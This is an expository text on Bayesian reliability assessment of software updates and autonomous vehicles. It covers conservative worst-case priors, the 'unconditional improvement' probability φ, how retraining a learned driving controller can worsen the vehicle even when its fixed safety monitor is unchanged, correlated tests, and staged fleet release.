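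Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this stronger claim unconditional improvement. It requires B to be no worse than A with probability φ however good or bad A turns out to be, so that for every interval I in which A's pfd might lie,

P(pfd of B ≤ pfd of A | pfd of A in I) = φ

A's failure-free record then leaves the assessor's confidence in the improvement at φ, whereas with the plain NWTES claim the same record can gradually reduce that confidence.

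Salako and colleagues had earlier tried a weaker condition, which applied the same probability φ separately to three ranges: A meets its goal, A is worse than a chosen higher level, and A is in between. This did not stop the eventual fall, because within the range where A meets its goal, the worst-case prior could still put the good cases at ε and the bad ones at pl. A long enough record for A would again make the bad ones more probable. Unconditional improvement prevents this by requiring the same split between good and bad at every value of A's pfd.

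### How much a long record is then worth

Finding the worst-case prior under unconditional improvement proved difficult, and the 2022 paper solves the problem only in the limit. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues assume some confidence θ that each version meets the goal and study cases where φ is higher than θ. They proved that as nA grows without bound, the worst-case confidence in B tends to

φ(1 − ε)^nB / [φ(1 − ε)^nB + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^nB]

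In the proof, each demand that A handles without failure shifts probability towards lower values of A's pfd, so as A's record grows, all the probability eventually gathers at the lowest value the prior allows for A. In the worst case, that value is ε, the highest that the belief in the goal permits. Under unconditional improvement, a share φ of this probability has B no worse than A, and in the worst case B's pfd is also ε. In the remaining 1 − φ, B is worse than A, and in the worst case its pfd is just above p.

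This is the single-version formula with φ in place of θ. With a very long record for A, the assessor can therefore use confidence in the improvement as confidence that B meets its goal. If B has not been tested, that confidence equals φ, and no further experience with A can raise it. A regulator who required 95% confidence could in theory accept B untested if φ were 0.95 or more.

If φ = 0.95 and θ = 0.9, with p = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 10⁻¹⁰ as before, and the regulator wants 99% confidence, B must handle about 167 million demands without failure even when A's record is unlimited. An assessor who knew nothing of A and started with 90% confidence that B meets its goal would need about 242 million. The difference, about 75 million, is the most that A's record can take off the requirement in this example. It is the same for any confidence target above 95%, because raising confidence in B from 90% to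 95% takes about 75 million failure-free demands. A larger reduction would need a higher φ, which requires a better argument for the change rather than more driving by A.

The theorem does not give the length of record A needs before confidence gets close to the limit. In the example that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues plotted, confidence in B rises steadily with A's record, without the initial dip or the later fall. A's record helps most while B has little experience of its own. As B's record grows, confidence in B approaches 1 with or without A's record.

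Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, extended this work on unconditional improvement, asking how far an assessor should discount evidence from before a change compared with evidence from after it. The thesis reports less pessimistic claims than earlier work in a broad set of practical situations. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, also extended it by combining A's record with a belief in perfection, for a system that must operate for an extended period without any accident. They found that the old record can add only so much, and that its value depends on the strength of the analysis supporting the change.

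### The same car in a new place or season

Zhao and colleagues also apply their theorem unchanged to a single car that has driven nA miles in one city and is about to move to another. In this case, φ is the assessor's confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the first. All the figures in the table of miles still apply.

A change of environment can also support unconditional improvement. Salako and colleagues describe a test environment that engineers have made harder than real use. The engineers present the more dangerous types of demand more often, but keep each type as it is in real use, so the system's chance of failing on that type does not change. The overall pfd is an average over the types, weighted by how often each occurs, so whatever the pfd is in use, it must be at least as high in testing. Doubt remains because a faulty test generator might alter the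 demands, or the engineers might have misjudged which types are dangerous. If they know only that some types tended to cause more failures in previous systems, they can claim an improvement on average, but not for this system.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. They count failures per traffic scenario. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which they use to motivate φ = 0.9. For each season, they assume 80% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. They want to show that it is at most 0.001 in summer. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report a worst-case confidence in this 0.001 bound of 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios.

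These figures seem too high for the stated beliefs. One prior that satisfies those beliefs gives 70% to a car with a failure probability of 0.0001 in both seasons and 10% to one with a probability just above 0.001 in both. It gives another 10% to a car that never fails in winter and has a failure probability just above 0.001 in summer, and the last 10% to one that always fails in winter and has a probability of 0.0001 in summer. After the same 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, this prior gives only 84.7% confidence, so the worst case can't be higher than that.

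Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also say that the benefit of winter driving levels off, but their example stops at 1,000 winter scenarios. Under the prior just described, confidence peaks at about 2,200 scenarios and then falls towards zero, for the same reason as with two versions of a car. Here the assessor may be able to defend unconditional improvement, which would stop a longer winter record from lowering confidence in the car. Summer is no worse for the car, however safe it was in winter, if adverse scenarios are rarer in summer and the car's chance of failing in each type of scenario is the same in both seasons.

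## Whether an update to a learning system can be called an improvement

All of these calculations, for reactors and for cars, require someone to supply a value for φ. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had done so, but they thought assessors could in some real cases, and they described four kinds of evidence that might support a value.

### Reasons for believing in an improvement

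Programmers fix bugs to make a program more reliable, and experience shows that they succeed more often than they make things worse. Littlewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an assessor could use φ = 0.5 as a cautious value, but it is too cautious to be much help. In Zhao and colleagues' example, version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. With φ = 0.5, version B would have to drive about 303 million such miles, which is more than the RAND study required with no prior beliefs. To defend a higher value, the assessor would need a record of how similar fixes turned out.

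Engineers may instead replace a component with a more reliable one, or add a safety check or monitor. Either change may introduce a design fault, so φ stays below 1, though Littlewood and colleagues expect strong confidence when a monitor is added.

The remaining possibility is program analysis, such as probabilistic symbolic execution, which compares a huge number of paths through a program with a formal specification and estimates bounds on the program's reliability. If the analysis were correct, covered every path and showed the new version to be better, φ could be 1. No analysis of complex software is that certain, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest basing φ on statistics about how well the verification tools have worked.

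Where numbers are hard to find, they say it may be easier to argue in words that the improvement is certain, and then vary φ to see how much the result changes. Varying φ is essential because an argument in words is unlikely to show whether φ is 1 or 0.99, and in the example above B needs 19 million more miles if it is 0.99.

An unchanged program also needs a φ if its operating environment changes, as happened when Ariane 5 reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4.

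### What remains when the update is a retrained model

Most of these arguments fail when the update consists of further training. A neural network has no explicit design derived from a specification, and Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, add that training leaves no record of its changes that could directly support verification. The developers therefore can't point to a particular fault they have removed. There is also no complete specification against which program analysis could check the network. Adding a monitor to a car justifies confidence in that update, but not in a later retraining of the controller that the monitor watches.

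The remaining argument is that the vehicle must be safer because its retrained controller crashes less in tests. Terrosi and colleagues tested this argument in a driving simulator. Their controller was a neural network that learned to drive by reinforcement learning, and they saved it at five stages of training. A separate safety monitor, which contained no machine learning and stayed the same throughout, used laser measurements of nearby objects to decide when to brake.

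Each of the five controllers drove the same 2,400 scenarios, made up of 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random seeds for each combination. Terrosi and colleagues first recorded every trip without the monitor. They then replayed each trip and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before any crash. In this set-up the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them.

Between the second and fifth stages of training, the controller improved at every level of traffic, and the vehicle as a whole got worse at every level:

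| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 to 0.29 | 76% to 57% | 0.120 to 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 to 0.32 | 73% to 54% | 0.130 to 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 to 0.51 | 75% to 60% | 0.173 to 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 to 0.55 | 74% to 60% | 0.192 to 0.220 |

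With twice as many vehicles, the controller alone crashed 26% less often, but the vehicle with its monitor crashed 18% more often. In training, the controller had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. Much like the Ariane platform, the monitor was unchanged but had a new environment, because the demands on it come from the controller.

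A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a controller creates 90 obvious hazards every million miles, of which the monitor resolves 99%, and 10 subtle ones, of which it resolves 20%. The vehicle has 0.9 + 8 = 8.9 crashes. Retraining reduces the obvious hazards to 10 but raises the subtle ones to 12. The controller now creates 78% fewer hazards, yet the vehicle has 0.1 + 9.6 = 9.7 crashes. Someone who assumed the monitor would still resolve 91% of all hazards, as it did before retraining, would expect about two crashes.

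In this calculation the vehicle gets worse only because one kind of hazard becomes more common. If the monitor's success rate for each kind stays fixed and no kind becomes more common, the vehicle can't get worse. An assessor could therefore support φ with evidence that retraining had made no kind of hazard more common. The assessor would also have to argue that the list of hazard kinds was complete.

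Terrosi and colleagues used an immature, very unsafe car so that they would have plenty of crashes to count. They say their result proves that the effect exists, but not whether it is common or rare in real cars. From the first stage of training to the fifth, the car became safer at every level of traffic. From one stage to the next, its crash rate fell in ten of the sixteen comparisons and rose in six. If that were typical of retraining, it would support a φ of only about 0.6, but a single training run can't show what is typical. They conclude that developers must assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part, which takes much more work than assessing each separately.

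Some updates lack even the argument that a better component makes the system safer. If developers retrain a controller to give a smoother ride or use less fuel, they have made no claim about safety, and the assessor has no reason to assign a high φ. Such an update might also do harm in a way the simulation left out. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a controller could learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely, but that make the monitor brake so hard that the car behind runs into the vehicle.

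### Clean tests that prove little

Developers can test the whole vehicle again after each update, but the value of a failure-free result depends on how they model the tests. Salako and Zhao examined the assumption that test outcomes are independent. They added one quantity to the usual model, the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. In the extreme case this probability is 1, and the system either passes every test or fails every test. If its pfd is 0.0001, it has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many there are.

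They considered assessors who gave a 5% probability to some positive dependence of this kind and another 5% to negative dependence, in which failures and successes tend to alternate. The worst-case confidence that the pfd was at most 0.0001 rose with the first clean tests, peaked and then fell towards zero. Only the doubt about positive dependence mattered. If tests are independent, any imperfect system will eventually fail, so an extremely long clean record is unlikely even for a very good one, but it remains very likely for a bad system whose outcomes all go the same way. This might happen if the tests are unrepresentatively easy, or if whoever checks the results misses failures. Test cases that closely resemble a learned controller's training data could be too easy in this way.

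Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that believing the software may be perfect prevents this fall in confidence. Under their formula, an assessor with 70% confidence that a reactor's protection software has no faults, and 5% doubt of this kind, would approach about 93% confidence as the software passed more tests. They say that nobody can expect driving software to be faultless, because it relies on imperfect machine learning, and in their vehicle example confidence again falls after enough miles without a failure. A few failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than none, because a failure followed by a success rules out the extreme case in which every outcome is the same.

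### One failure probability for every road

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects to giving a car a single probability of an accident per mile, because the risk varies with the driving conditions. Popov's invented example has five conditions, the most dangerous of which has an expected accident probability of 0.0066 per mile and makes up about 10% of driving. A fleet drives 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the most dangerous condition. Popov's model updates the risk in each condition separately, along with how often each condition is likely to occur. After these miles, confidence that the overall accident probability is at most 0.003 falls from 82% to 76%.

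The fall comes from the change in expected use. Because the fleet spent so many miles in the most dangerous condition, the model raises that condition's expected share of future driving from 10% to 23%, which increases the expected accident probability from 0.00229 to 0.00245. With the original shares, the same clean miles would have reduced it to 0.00195. The pessimistic result is therefore right only if the test miles reliably indicate where people will drive.

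Popov also reports that CBI gives 92.6% confidence in the 0.003 bound, slightly more than ordinary Bayesian inference with a complete prior. That figure comes from a mistake, because a worst case can't be better than one of the cases it covers. The calculation places 82% of the probability at 0.001, although Popov's prior gives only 2.8% to values that low. If the 82% is placed at 0.003, the highest value the stated belief allows, confidence stays at 82% after the clean miles. That is still above Popov's 76%, so the objection still holds after the correction.

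Salako and Muhammad respond to it in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They say that CBI is conservative only relative to its statistical model, so it would have been conservative here if the model had included the driving conditions. They could add that Popov's model also makes a strong assumption, that driving in one condition is no evidence about the risk in another. Popov accepts that this may be hard to justify, since one fault can cause accidents in several conditions. But he replies that using a single probability goes to the opposite extreme, by treating a mile in one condition as equally strong evidence about all of them.

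The dispute matters for φ because retraining may make a car safer in four conditions and less safe in the fifth. Whether the new version is an improvement then depends on how much driving is done in the fifth condition, so a φ that an assessor can defend for one city may be wrong for another.

### Logs that omit the type of failure

A safety monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. Salako and Muhammad calculated what happens when a log records that the monitor failed but not how. In their example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor's failure probability per decision is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and needs 95% confidence in a looser bound. If there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference.

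Suppose that the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. To get back to 95% confidence, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions if the log omits the type of failure, but about 10 trillion if the log includes it. Even the larger figure depends on assuming that neither type of failure can have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. An assessor who can set a minimum only for the two types combined will never regain any confidence, because the worst-case prior can then give every good monitor a zero probability of making the mistake that has just occurred. One such mistake therefore rules out every good monitor.

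The less detailed log gives the more favourable result, and an assessor who relies on it may believe that the calculation is cautious. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest.

A log that doesn't record failure types could also hide the effect of an update. If engineers change the threshold at which a monitor intervenes, they may remove many false alarms but add a few missed dangers. The total number of failures would then fall, and the update would look like an improvement in that log. Salako and Muhammad say that their results hold only between significant software updates, and they count further training and a changed threshold as such updates.

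### Releasing the new version in stages

An assessor who can't defend a useful φ can still make a more limited claim about the new version. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, start with a small fleet and ask how likely it is to complete a limited amount of further driving without an accident. The "confidence horizon" is how much further the fleet can drive before the probability of an accident reaches a limit the decision maker has accepted. Safe driving extends the horizon, which can justify a larger fleet. But a larger fleet covers the same distance in less time, so the decision maker has to limit its growth to what the record of safe driving supports.

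Bishop and colleagues use CBI for this. A simpler, invented example with the uniform prior shows the arithmetic. After n miles without an accident, the chance of completing another m without one is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A fleet with 9 million accident-free miles has a 90% chance of completing another million. If it has 100 cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year, it will reach that horizon in a year, and 200 cars would reach it in six months. If the million miles pass without an accident, the next 90% horizon is about 1.11 million miles, so the 100-car fleet could grow by 11% and still take a year to reach it.

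The accepted risk applies to each stage separately, so in this example seven stages with a 10% risk each leave only a 48% chance of no accident. The method is easier to apply to a few trucks in an open-cast mine than to cars sold to millions of people, because the trucks do a limited task in a protected place and there is less pressure to change them quickly.

After each retraining, φ also has to be reassessed. The retrained controller has to start with a small fleet and build up its own record if nobody can defend a value of φ for it. A manufacturer that retrains often may replace each version before its record is long enough to justify a larger fleet.
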